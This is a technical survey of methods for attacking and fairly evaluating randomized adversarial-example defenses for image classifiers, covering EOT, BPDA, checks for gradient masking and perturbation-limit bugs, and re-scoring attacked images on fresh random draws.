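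Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested how much averaging had contributed to earlier attacks. They first defended an ImageNet classifier by rotating each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. An attack using 50 gradient computations per image succeeded on every image, whether it took ten steps and averaged five random draws at each, or took 50 steps with one draw at each. They then reran five published attacks with a single draw per step, changing only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

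| Target | Original attack, steps × draws | Success | One draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 steps | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 steps | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 steps | 96.1% |

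The pruning result suggests that the designers' own attack failed mainly because it took only one step. In the resizing result, 200 gradient computations worked as well as 30,000 with the same step size, so the gradients for different patterns must have largely agreed. The fourth row is weaker evidence about randomized defenses because the defense it covers keeps only the largest activations and uses no random numbers. The earlier attackers had added noise themselves to estimate its gradient.

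Gao and colleagues conclude that most of these defenses have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD, and that EOT helps only against defenses with more randomness. They don't suggest that evaluators should stop using EOT. The shortfalls of one to four points in three rows would hardly matter when an attack is meant to break a defense completely, but they could change the verdict on a partial break. Comparing attacks by total gradient computations, as Gao and colleagues do, also favors attacks that take many steps with one draw each, because an attacker with enough hardware can compute the draws within a step in parallel but has to run the steps one after another.

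They also doubt that more randomness would help the defender. A heavily randomized defense usually has to train its network on transformed images to keep clean accuracy acceptable, and that training makes the network's answer depend less on the random draw. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works through an example with two classes of numbers, centered on −1 and +1, and an attacker who can move each number by 1.

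| Version of the classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Random shift, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Random shift, refitted, large vote | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The last column leaves out inputs that were already wrong before the attack. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all inputs that remain correct, which is 50% in every row, so the random shift did not improve robust accuracy in this example. It lowered clean accuracy, which raised the surviving share and made randomness appear to protect the classifier, and retraining and voting appear to remove that protection.

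### Components without a usable gradient

EOT averages gradients over random draws, so each draw must have a useful gradient. Many image transforms don't provide one. Reducing the number of brightness levels, for instance, makes the output a step function of the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their 2018 study, works around this. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which traces the loss back to the pixels. The attacker uses the real component in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass only. If the component g leaves the picture looking much the same, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged:

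$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Using the substitute in both passes is far less effective and sometimes fails completely, because the attacker is then attacking a different classifier. Even when BPDA works, each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. If the component is also random, the attacker computes a BPDA gradient for each draw and averages the gradients.

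The quality of the substitute matters a great deal. To evaluate the barrage of random transforms, Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each transform and used those networks in the backward pass. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt the defense and compared this approach with two alternatives. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 40 attack steps.

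| Gradient used for the transforms | Accuracy, nearly full barrage | Accuracy, differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks for most transforms | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where one exists, imitation elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The right-hand column is a useful control because every transform there has an exact gradient, so the imitation networks weren't needed. Using them overstated robust accuracy by 39 points. An attack that treated the transforms as if they did nothing was stronger than one that used the imitation networks.

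Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. The imitation networks compute each output pixel from input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they can't reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. They were trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they receive images that other transforms have already altered. The barrage also chains several transforms together, and one inaccurate gradient can ruin the gradient for the whole chain. Raff and colleagues could not release their code or weights, so these figures are for a reconstruction on a smaller dataset and don't directly replace the original ones. They do show that the original attack method was weak. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future defenses of this kind use only differentiable transforms, so that evaluators can test them reliably.

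### What to average, and momentum

Even exact gradients may be too noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defense from differentiable transforms and automatically tuned its settings to maximize robust accuracy. Under standard EOT, it kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette and would have looked excellent. Their improved attack reduced its accuracy to 6.34%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, with 33.83% accuracy under standard EOT and 29.91% under the improved attack.

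One improvement was to the loss. Standard EOT usually averages the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Each draw then affects the averaged gradient roughly in proportion to the probability it gives to wrong labels. A draw that puts 99.9% on the true label has about a thousandth of the weight of one that puts 0.1% on it, so the gradient comes mostly from draws that the attack has already fooled. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the network's raw scores over the draws, then maximized the gap between the highest wrong score and the true label's score. Of the loss functions they compared, this one gave the least variable gradients and the strongest attacks.

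They also used momentum, which adds a fraction γ of the previous update direction to each new gradient:

$$g^{(t)}=\gamma\,g^{(t-1)}+\hat g_N^{(t)}.$$

Momentum averages over the draws from earlier steps without requiring new ones. If the true gradient barely changes between steps, γ = 0.5 reduces noise as much as tripling the number of draws, and γ = 0.9 as much as multiplying it by 19. But the older gradients come from slightly different images, so a larger γ is not always better. Sitawarin and colleagues found the best value hard to predict and combined several. Their attack left 51% accuracy without momentum, and 23% with momentum but without the new loss. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy leveled off.

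The 25.24% measured on the barrage came from 40 steps of standard EOT, so it may well be too high. The tuned defense was also worse than ordinary adversarial training, which kept 37.10% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.30% on CIFAR-10 without randomness.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues tested a simpler combination of momentum and EOT on two randomized defenses in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. The first was the barrage, with one, five or ten transforms per query. The second was Trash is Treasure, which alters each incoming picture by running an attack on a helper network, then classifies the altered picture with a second network. The original Trash is Treasure paper had reported that EOT succeeded at most 20% of the time. The new attack used ten steps, ten draws per step and γ = 0.5, within the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

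| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under EOT with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage, 1 transform | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| Barrage, 5 transforms | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| Barrage, 10 transforms | 92.5% | 43.5% |
| Trash is Treasure, large pretrained networks | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Trash is Treasure, original networks | 76.6% | 26.2% |

The attack was stronger than the two rivals that Rathbun and colleagues tried, but neither rival averaged over draws, so the comparison doesn't show how much momentum added. More transforms may bring more robustness, but the first three rows don't establish that, because more transforms also make the gradients noisier and the attacker had only 100 gradient computations per image. The attack also takes its gradient with respect to the transformed picture, which amounts to using the identity function in the backward pass. On Imagenette, the reconstructed barrage kept 11 more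 points of accuracy against that substitute than against exact gradients.

### Gradients that cancel

Everything so far assumes that a higher average loss means a lower p. This can be false, and when it is, taking more draws won't help.

In the coin toss between classifiers A and B, the average gradient was zero at the starting point, which is a mild form of the problem. A random start usually fixes this. If the attack starts at 0.1, A's gradient is slightly larger than B's, so the attack moves up to 1 and fools A, which gives the correct single-draw accuracy of 50%.

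Following the averaged gradient can fail even with a random start. Suppose the input is the point (0, 0) in a plane, and the attacker can move it up to a distance of 1 in any direction. Classifier A errs when the first coordinate is above 0.8, and B errs when the second is above 0.8. Moving to (1, 0) fools A and moving to (0, 1) fools B, but fooling both would require a distance of at least 1.13, so single-draw accuracy is 50% again. The averaged gradient at the start points diagonally, and following it leads to (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither.

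The attack has correctly maximized the EOT objective. If each classifier's loss is log(1 + e^(s − 0.8)), where s is its coordinate, the average loss is 0.65 at the diagonal point and 0.58 at (1, 0). The attacker therefore stops at the diagonal point and measures 100% robust accuracy on a defense whose true figure is 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag explain why this happens with linear classifiers. At each step, the averaged gradient equals the gradient of one auxiliary classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights, so PGD attacks a classifier that the defender may never use. In their experiments with two-network ensembles, they calculated the average over both networks exactly, so it had no sampling noise. A random start raised measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.80%, and ten restarts raised it to 62.95%. Extra restarts should never weaken an attack, but they did here because the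 attacker kept the restart with the highest average loss, which was not always the one that fooled the most networks.

Their own network-by-network attack, ARC, avoids this by rejecting any change that raises expected accuracy. It makes repeated passes through the networks, starting with the one the defender is most likely to choose. For each network, it uses a linear approximation near the current image to estimate the distance and direction to the nearest point where the label would change. If that point is within reach of the current step, ARC blends the direction into the existing perturbation with just enough weight to fool that network.

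ARC reduced robust accuracy by 20 points on the small ResNet-20 ensemble, and Dbouk and Shanbhag found reductions with other networks too. They trained the same type of two-network defense with four other architectures on CIFAR-10, and with a larger network on ImageNet, where they used a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Ensemble, averaged gradient | Ensemble, ARC |
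|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the ensemble looks better than the single network under the averaged attack, but ARC shows that it is worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the defender used each network. Robust accuracy under ARC was highest when the defender always used the first network, with no randomization.

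ARC has to visit every network the defense might choose, so it is practical only when there are few of them. It can't visit every possible noise pattern or every setting of 30 image transforms. Against defenses that use this kind of randomness, an evaluator can still guard against cancellation by producing several candidate alterations for each image, some from averaged gradients and some from attacks on individual draws. The evaluator then keeps the candidate with the lowest estimated p instead of the one with the highest average loss.

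## Check that the attack works and stays within its limit

An attack may leave some images correctly classified because the defense is robust or because the attack is weak. A result of 0% robust accuracy can also be wrong, if a bug lets the attack alter the images by more than the limit allows. Evaluators have checks for both errors.

### Fix the randomness, then restore it

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to make the defense use the same random numbers for every query, so that the attack faces a deterministic classifier. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack itself probably has a fault. Once it succeeds, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate starts to fall.

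The success to expect from an attack depends on the network behind the defense. An ordinary network's accuracy should drop to about 0%. An adversarially trained network may keep nearly half its accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues' network did, so the evaluator should compare the result with that of a direct attack on the same network without the defense.

One way to restore the randomness gradually is to rotate through a short list of fixed seeds. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, using lists of 1 to 100 seeds. They attacked it with A-PGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack, the standard set of automated attacks for comparing defenses.

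| Noise patterns in rotation | Accuracy under A-PGD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

In the first row, A-PGD failed on two images out of three even though using one noise pattern leaves no randomness, which suggests the attack may be weak. Later attacks on DiffPure have surpassed A-PGD, so these figures are too high and don't establish how much the randomness contributes.

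If the defense rotates through only three patterns, the attacker can compute the exact average gradient from three gradients per step. If accuracy stays high even then, the cause can't be too few draws, and the evaluator should look for gradients that cancel or a component with no usable gradient. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also evaluate a deterministic version.

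Carlini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the other parts of a defense. Designers often add components unrelated to security, for example to recover lost clean accuracy. The evaluator can remove everything meant to protect the network and attack what remains. If the remaining network still looks robust, one of the non-security components is probably obstructing the attack.

### Raise the steps and the draws until accuracy stops falling

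Stopping an attack too early overstates robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack breaks any more images. On CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, they expect PGD to stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, though they cite a case that needed a million steps. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a small computing budget is a weak justification for a high accuracy figure.

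For a randomized defense, the evaluator has to vary the number of steps, the step size and the number of draws separately, because doubling the steps alone can wrongly suggest that the attack has converged. In the earlier example of a noisy pixel value, large steps kept the attack from improving however long it ran, so doubling the number of steps would have changed nothing. Smaller steps, or more draws per step, would have helped. The evaluator also has to try several random starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten have worked well.

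### Plot the loss

If the attack is working, the loss on a single image should rise fairly steadily from step to step. If it jumps up and down instead, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step size. On a randomized defense, the loss also changes with every random draw, so a plot of the loss is easier to read if the evaluator computes every point on the same large set of draws.

A second kind of plot shows the loss as the image moves in a straight line away from the original. The evaluator can draw it three times, with fresh random numbers at every point, with one fixed set, and with an average over many sets. If the curve is jagged only with fresh numbers, averaging over more draws should help. If it stays jagged with fixed numbers, some other part of the defense is causing gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. More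 draws will not fix this, so the attacker needs a substitute for the component responsible, as in BPDA.

### Raise the limit until every image should fail

Some results are impossible for any classifier. If an attacker may change each brightness value by up to 128 out of 255, they can turn every picture the same uniform gray. The classifier then has no information about the true label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right only 10% of the time on average. With a limit of 255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, and accuracy should be 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the limit up to that point. Accuracy should never rise as the limit grows, and an attack that takes many small steps should never do worse than one that takes a single large step.

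*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on paper-ballot classifiers, reports two failures of this kind on a ResNet-20 network. On one set of ballot images, a multi-step attack with momentum left 16% accuracy at a limit of 255/255. On another, a single gradient step reduced accuracy to 0% at that limit, while every multi-step attack left some images correctly classified. The researchers treated both results as signs of gradient masking and worked on a stronger attack.

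A weak attack can pass even the 10% bound. At 255/255 there are a great many adversarial examples, so an attack may find one easily but still miss the small ones at 8/255.

### Search without gradients

A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker without gradients can do, so a gradient attack should find nearly all the adversarial examples that cruder searches find. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing this by trying a few hundred thousand random alterations of each of about a hundred images. They stress comparing the results image by image, because two attacks with the same average success may break different images. Any image that only the random search breaks is evidence that the gradient attack has a fault.

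This check works poorly on randomized defenses. Carlini and colleagues note that randomness is the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail, so their failure is not reassuring. Their success can also mislead. If a defense labels an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time, 300,000 random alterations will produce about 3,000 errors by chance. An alteration counts only if it keeps fooling the defense when the defense is run again with new randomness.

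Lucas and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the seed first. A full grid over all 3,072 brightness values would be too large to search, so they choose between one and six random directions and search only the alterations that combine them. They try 1,001 points when there is one direction, and nine values along each direction when there are six, which gives up to 531,441 points. They then try the same number of random points and run PGD, both within the same small space.

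They tested the method on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Earlier work had already shown that this defense masks gradients. For each search, the table gives the share of vulnerable images it found, where an image counts as vulnerable if at least one search broke it.

| Search | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
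| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended network, PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image. On the defended network, it missed 14% of the images that some search had broken. Adversarial examples existed for those images, but the gradients did not lead to them. The gap was larger in six directions, where the grid found every vulnerable image and PGD with 20 starts found 83%.

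A grid search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because six of 3,072 directions cover almost none of the permitted changes. Lucas and colleagues also demonstrated the search only on a defense whose flaw they already knew.

### Try the attack on a defense that is known to be broken

Carlini and colleagues recommend running any new attack on defenses that others have already broken, or on networks built to be insecure, because it is easy to write an attack that works on nothing.

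Well-known attacks need the same test, because different software libraries contain different versions of them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks. It scores each attack by how closely it matches the best result any attack achieved, over a range of perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, one library's A-PGD code scored 90.9%, while another's scored 26%. The paper attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. An evaluator who used the second version could have concluded that a defense was stronger than it was.

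Breaking an old defense shows that the attack code works, but the new defense may obstruct the attack in a way the old one did not. A better test would be to run the attack on a version of the new defense altered so that it certainly has adversarial examples.

### Plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) describe such a test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps all the layers except the last, so most of what might obstruct an attack stays in place. It then replaces the last layer with a new one, separately for each test image x:

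1. Create a set of inner points, consisting of x and random alterations of x that stay well inside the limit ε. Create a second set of random alterations at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Run both sets through the defended network up to the last layer and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer that answers "0" for the inner points and "1" for the points at the edge, and rescale its weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original's.
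4. Check that the new classifier labels every one of these points correctly. If it doesn't, skip the image. If it does, each point at the edge is an adversarial example, because it lies within the limit and gets a different label from x.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on x and record whether it finds any input within the limit that gets the label "1".
6. Try about as many random alterations as the attack made queries, and record whether any of those gets the label "1".

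An attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. A perfect attack would score 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The random alterations provide a baseline. If an attack passes but succeeds no more often than they do, it passed only because the test was easy.

The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points, which make the new classifier more robust, or easier by adding points at the edge, which plant more adversarial examples. Moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted points also makes the test harder, because it leaves less room for adversarial examples around them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails the test if no version allows this. Otherwise, the attack's score must still be well above the random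 baseline.

One of their examples shows why the test's difficulty matters. Three attacks on the same defense left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the researchers moved the boundary closer to the planted points, the two weaker attacks began to fail the test, while the strongest succeeded every time.

Zimmermann and colleagues examined 13 published defenses. For 11 of them, the designers' own attacks failed the test. Two of those 11 had not yet been broken, which made them the most informative cases. The designers' attack on the first scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example 96% of the time. The researchers found in the code that part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack. They froze that part and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

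The second defense used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, so the test needs two versions. The attacker must find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version and an example that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. It scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to less than 12%.

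Two of the faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack code was sound, but the evaluators ran it against the label the network predicted instead of the true label. When the network was already wrong about an image, the attack sometimes corrected it. This mistake had no effect in the test because the planted-example classifier is always right about the original image. In the other, random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test hard enough to be useful.

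A failed test means that the evaluation is not evidence of a defense's strength, but it doesn't show that the defense is weak. An attack can fail the test and still break a defense. Zimmermann and colleagues found four improved attacks that had sharply reduced accuracy but scored below 0.95 on the test, which suggests that better attacks on those defenses exist. A randomized defense's features change from draw to draw, so the evaluator must also confirm that the planted points keep the label "1" on new draws.

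### A defense that combines many layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense on which many of these checks were later used. The defense makes four copies of each CIFAR-10 picture, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and color. It then enlarges the copies to a common size and stacks them, and the network classifies the stack as a single input.

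The second part of the defense relies on the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the activations of each layer and found that an attack on the final answer barely affected the predictions of earlier layers. An altered picture of a dog that the full network calls a car still looks like a dog to the middle layers. The defense therefore combines the predictions from all the layers by a rule called CrossMax:

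1. From each layer's class scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate by giving large scores.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gave it, so that one enthusiastic layer can't carry a class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score that remains. The class with the largest result wins.

The strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Under the variant of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, at the usual limit of 8/255, it kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best published defenses at the time, which needed compute-intensive adversarial training, scored 73.71% and 42.67%. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan added light adversarial training, their defense scored 78.13% and 51.28%.

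Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results with this variant warrant caution because they ran it only at the end, on 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100, and didn't tune it against their defense. They left it untuned to be fair to the other defenses on the leaderboard, but Carlini and colleagues consider an existing attack with default settings insufficient for any new defense. Evaluators need an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense.

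CrossMax also hinders gradient attacks by design. The third-highest score for a class comes from one layer, but as the attacker raises that score, a different layer takes third place and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game and count it as a strength. The switching between layers could equally cause gradient masking, since it makes adversarial examples harder to find without necessarily removing them.

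They offered two arguments against that explanation. First, they varied the steps of CrossMax on an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, at a limit of 4/255. It scored 22% with both subtractions in the order above, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed. They reached the same conclusion about the order on their full defense, and thought accidental gradient masking very unlikely. But CrossMax only rearranges the networks' finished scores, so it could gain 18 points as easily by hindering the attack's search as by being robust. Second, they argued that attacks on the defense produced changes that people could recognize as features of the target class, which suggests that the defense's gradients carry real information about the picture.

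### The first critique and its bug

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues published a short critique, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They plotted the loss with fresh, fixed and averaged random numbers, and concluded that both the randomness and the method of combining layers caused severe gradient masking. The planted-example test, with a pass rate of only 60%, also suggested masking. In the first version of the paper, they reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero.

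In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes trying to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every change, and getting different results. When he examined the critics' code, he found that the attack ran PGD up to 20 times in succession. Each run kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but every run after the first started from the previous run's output instead of the original image, so the changes accumulated.

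| PGD run | Largest change to any brightness value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | up to 160/255 |

By the sixteenth run, the attacker could in principle have turned every picture into the same uniform gray. Low accuracy at that distance isn't evidence against a defense that claims robustness at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must stay within the defense's stated limit, and that success beyond it may be interesting but doesn't count as a break.

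Fort raised the problem in December 2024. Jie Zhang, the critique's first author, confirmed it by email on December 10. Two days later, Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake".

None of the earlier checks would have exposed this bug. An oversized attack succeeds easily against a fixed seed, reaches 0% when the limit is removed, and finds planted examples unless the test measures distance for itself. The PGD function was also correct when run alone, and the error lay in the code that called it repeatedly. The check that works is to compare the saved images with the originals:

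$$\max_{j}\ |x'_j-x_j|\ \le\ \frac{8}{255}\quad\text{for every image,}$$

where j runs over all 3,072 brightness values. If the images are ordinary 8-bit files, the largest difference must be 8 or less. The revised version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* advises attackers to save their images and score them in a separate script. That script should load the originals directly from the test set, because a distance computed inside the attack may use the same wrong starting point as the attack itself.

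### What the corrected attack found

With the bug fixed, Zhang and colleagues still had a large break, though no longer a near-total one. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left the defense with 61.8% accuracy. Successive adaptive attacks, built from standard techniques including averaging over the randomness, lowered this to 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and finally 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14%.

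An attack can still have much room to improve after its progress slows. Going from 32.6% to 27.5% gained the attackers only five points, and an evaluator might reasonably have concluded that the attack was near its best. The last improvement gained 16 more, lowering robust accuracy to 11.3%. That figure is itself only an upper bound, and its precision and whether it refutes the original claim are separate questions.

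Fort maintains that the defense keeps meaningful robustness. In a January 2025 note, he reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attacks within the limit. He used a version that combined all 54 layers of a large network, and says Zhang and colleagues attacked a much weaker demonstration model from a public notebook. His figure and their 14% can both be right because they come from different attacks on different models. However, his figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, reported by a designer of the defense, and it is less than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan had claimed.

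His second argument is about what should count as a break. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two altered pictures that the defense had misclassified, a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. He gave the audience a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, some successful attacks may not be errors by the classifier. Two pictures and a short list of options can't establish how often that happens. Someone would need to collect people's answers on a random sample of the attacked images. Until then, the benchmark's rule applies to this defense as it does to the others on the leaderboard.

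## Score the attacked inputs on fresh randomness

An attack on a randomized defense may record a success only because the defense drew unlucky random numbers on one query. Re-scoring the saved images on fresh draws after the attack has finished removes these false successes.

### Stopping at the first error

Suppose a randomized defense labels an image correctly 95% of the time, and an attack checks the label at each of its 100 steps. Suppose also that the attack is useless, so the 95% never changes. The chance that all 100 labels are correct is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the attack stops at the first wrong label and counts it as a success, the measured robust accuracy on a set of such images will be about 0.6%. With fresh randomness, the defense would still label the attacked images correctly 95% of the time.

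Restarts make this worse. With 100 steps and ten restarts, the attack checks the label 1,000 times. Even a defense that errs on one query in 1,000 would then appear to have 37% robust accuracy.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) treat each answer from a randomized defense as the toss of a biased coin. They point out that one wrong answer doesn't show that the defense usually gets the image wrong, so their attack, which targets defenses that clean images with diffusion models, keeps working on an image after the defense mislabels it.

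Stopping an attack at the first wrong label also leaves the attacker with a weak adversarial image. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, plotted the loss during attacks on one image and found that it was much lower at the first wrong label than in later steps. If an evaluator stops there and accepts the recorded success, the result will understate robust accuracy. Re-scoring that image will probably overstate it instead, because a longer attack would have found a more damaging alteration. The evaluator should run the attack to the end before re-scoring anything.

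### Taking the worst of several restarts

Evaluators often run an attack from several random starting points and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. This is sound for a deterministic defense, because anyone can reproduce the wrong label, but it biases the result against a randomized defense.

Suppose ten restarts produce ten altered versions of an image, and the defense labels each one correctly 80% of the time. The evaluator tests each version on some number of draws and reports the lowest score.

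| Draws per version | Lowest of the ten scores, on average | Same version on fresh draws, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 80% |
| 20 | 66% | 80% |
| 100 | 74% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 80% |

Adding draws shrinks the error but doesn't eliminate it. The evaluator can choose the version that scored lowest, and should when the versions really differ. But reporting the score used to make that choice is a mistake, because that score is low partly through luck. A second test on new draws gives an unbiased estimate of p for the chosen version.

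Choosing between attacks raises the same problem. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) report two attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the corrected version of the critique that had contained the distance bug. One attack left 11.3% accuracy and the other 13.8%, while taking the better of the two left 10.9%. Accuracy varied by about 2.4 points between repeated runs. If the same random draws were used both to choose the better attack and to score it, selection alone could explain the drop from 11.3% to 10.9%.

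### The re-scoring procedure

1. Before the attack starts, choose a rule for saving one altered version of each image. It could be the version from the last step, or the one with the highest average loss.
2. Attack every image in the test sample, including those that the defense mislabels before any alteration, and don't stop at a wrong label.
3. Save the chosen version of each image and discard the attack's own verdict.
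4. Check in a separate script that every saved image is within the limit.
5. Run each saved image through the defense m times with new random numbers, and record all m labels.
6. Calculate robust accuracy from those labels.

If the rule in step 1 compares versions by their scores, the draws used for the comparison must not be among the m draws in step 5.

Saving the last version of an attacked image seems to work about as well as saving the version with the highest loss. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with PGD, saving the last version of each image, and with A-PGD, saving the highest-loss version. With 50 draws per image, accuracy was 41.76% under PGD and 42.75% under A-PGD. The two attacks also set their step sizes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the saving rule, but neither rule appears to have weakened the attack much.

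Step 2 departs from the normal practice of skipping images that the defense already gets wrong and counting them as broken. That works for a deterministic defense, but a randomized defense may have gotten an image wrong by bad luck. Suppose the defense labels every unaltered image correctly 90% of the time, and the attack lowers this to 50%. An evaluator who checks each image once will skip a tenth of them and count them as broken, and half of the rest will fail after the attack. The evaluator therefore measures 45%, although the true single-draw robust accuracy is 50%. Re-scoring the skipped images unaltered would make the result too high, because the defense gets them right 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attacked all their images for this reason.

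Saving the images also makes it faster to add draws later. For a defense based on an energy-based model, Du and colleagues needed 13 minutes per image for a full evaluation but 27 seconds to re-score a saved image.

### Calculating the score from the recorded labels

Let c be the number of correct labels among the m draws for image i. The estimate of single-draw robust accuracy is the average of c/m over the n images:

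$$\hat R_{\text{single}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{m}.$$

A larger m makes this estimate less noisy but doesn't change what it measures. If the deployed system combines several draws into one answer, the evaluator divides the recorded draws into groups of the same number and scores each group's combined answer. For example, if the system votes over ten draws, fifty recorded draws give five votes to score.

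The evaluator has to combine draws exactly as the deployed system does. Some defenses take a majority vote over the predicted labels, and others average the network's raw class scores and pick the highest. These methods can give different answers. If the true label leads by 1 point on two draws and trails by 5 on a third, it wins the majority vote but loses on the average. An evaluator who plans to average needs to save the class scores as well as the labels.

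### The case for scoring the averaged classifier

Hill and colleagues argue that the average is the only fair thing to score. If f(T(x)) is the list of class scores that a network gives to an image after a random transformation T, they define the defended classifier as

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[f(T(x))\right],$$

and its answer is the class with the highest average score. F is deterministic even though T is random, so each altered image either fools it or doesn't. F is also exactly what an EOT attack tries to fool. Nobody can compute F exactly, but averaging enough draws approximates it as closely as the evaluator wants.

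Attackers and defenders had been scoring randomized defenses with one draw or with the few draws that the attack used for its gradients. Hill and colleagues consider this unsound for borderline images. Their defense makes 1,500 small random changes to each image, guided by an energy-based model. They found many images whose predicted label varied when they averaged about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. With 10 draws, an evaluator might count such an image as broken even though F classifies it correctly.

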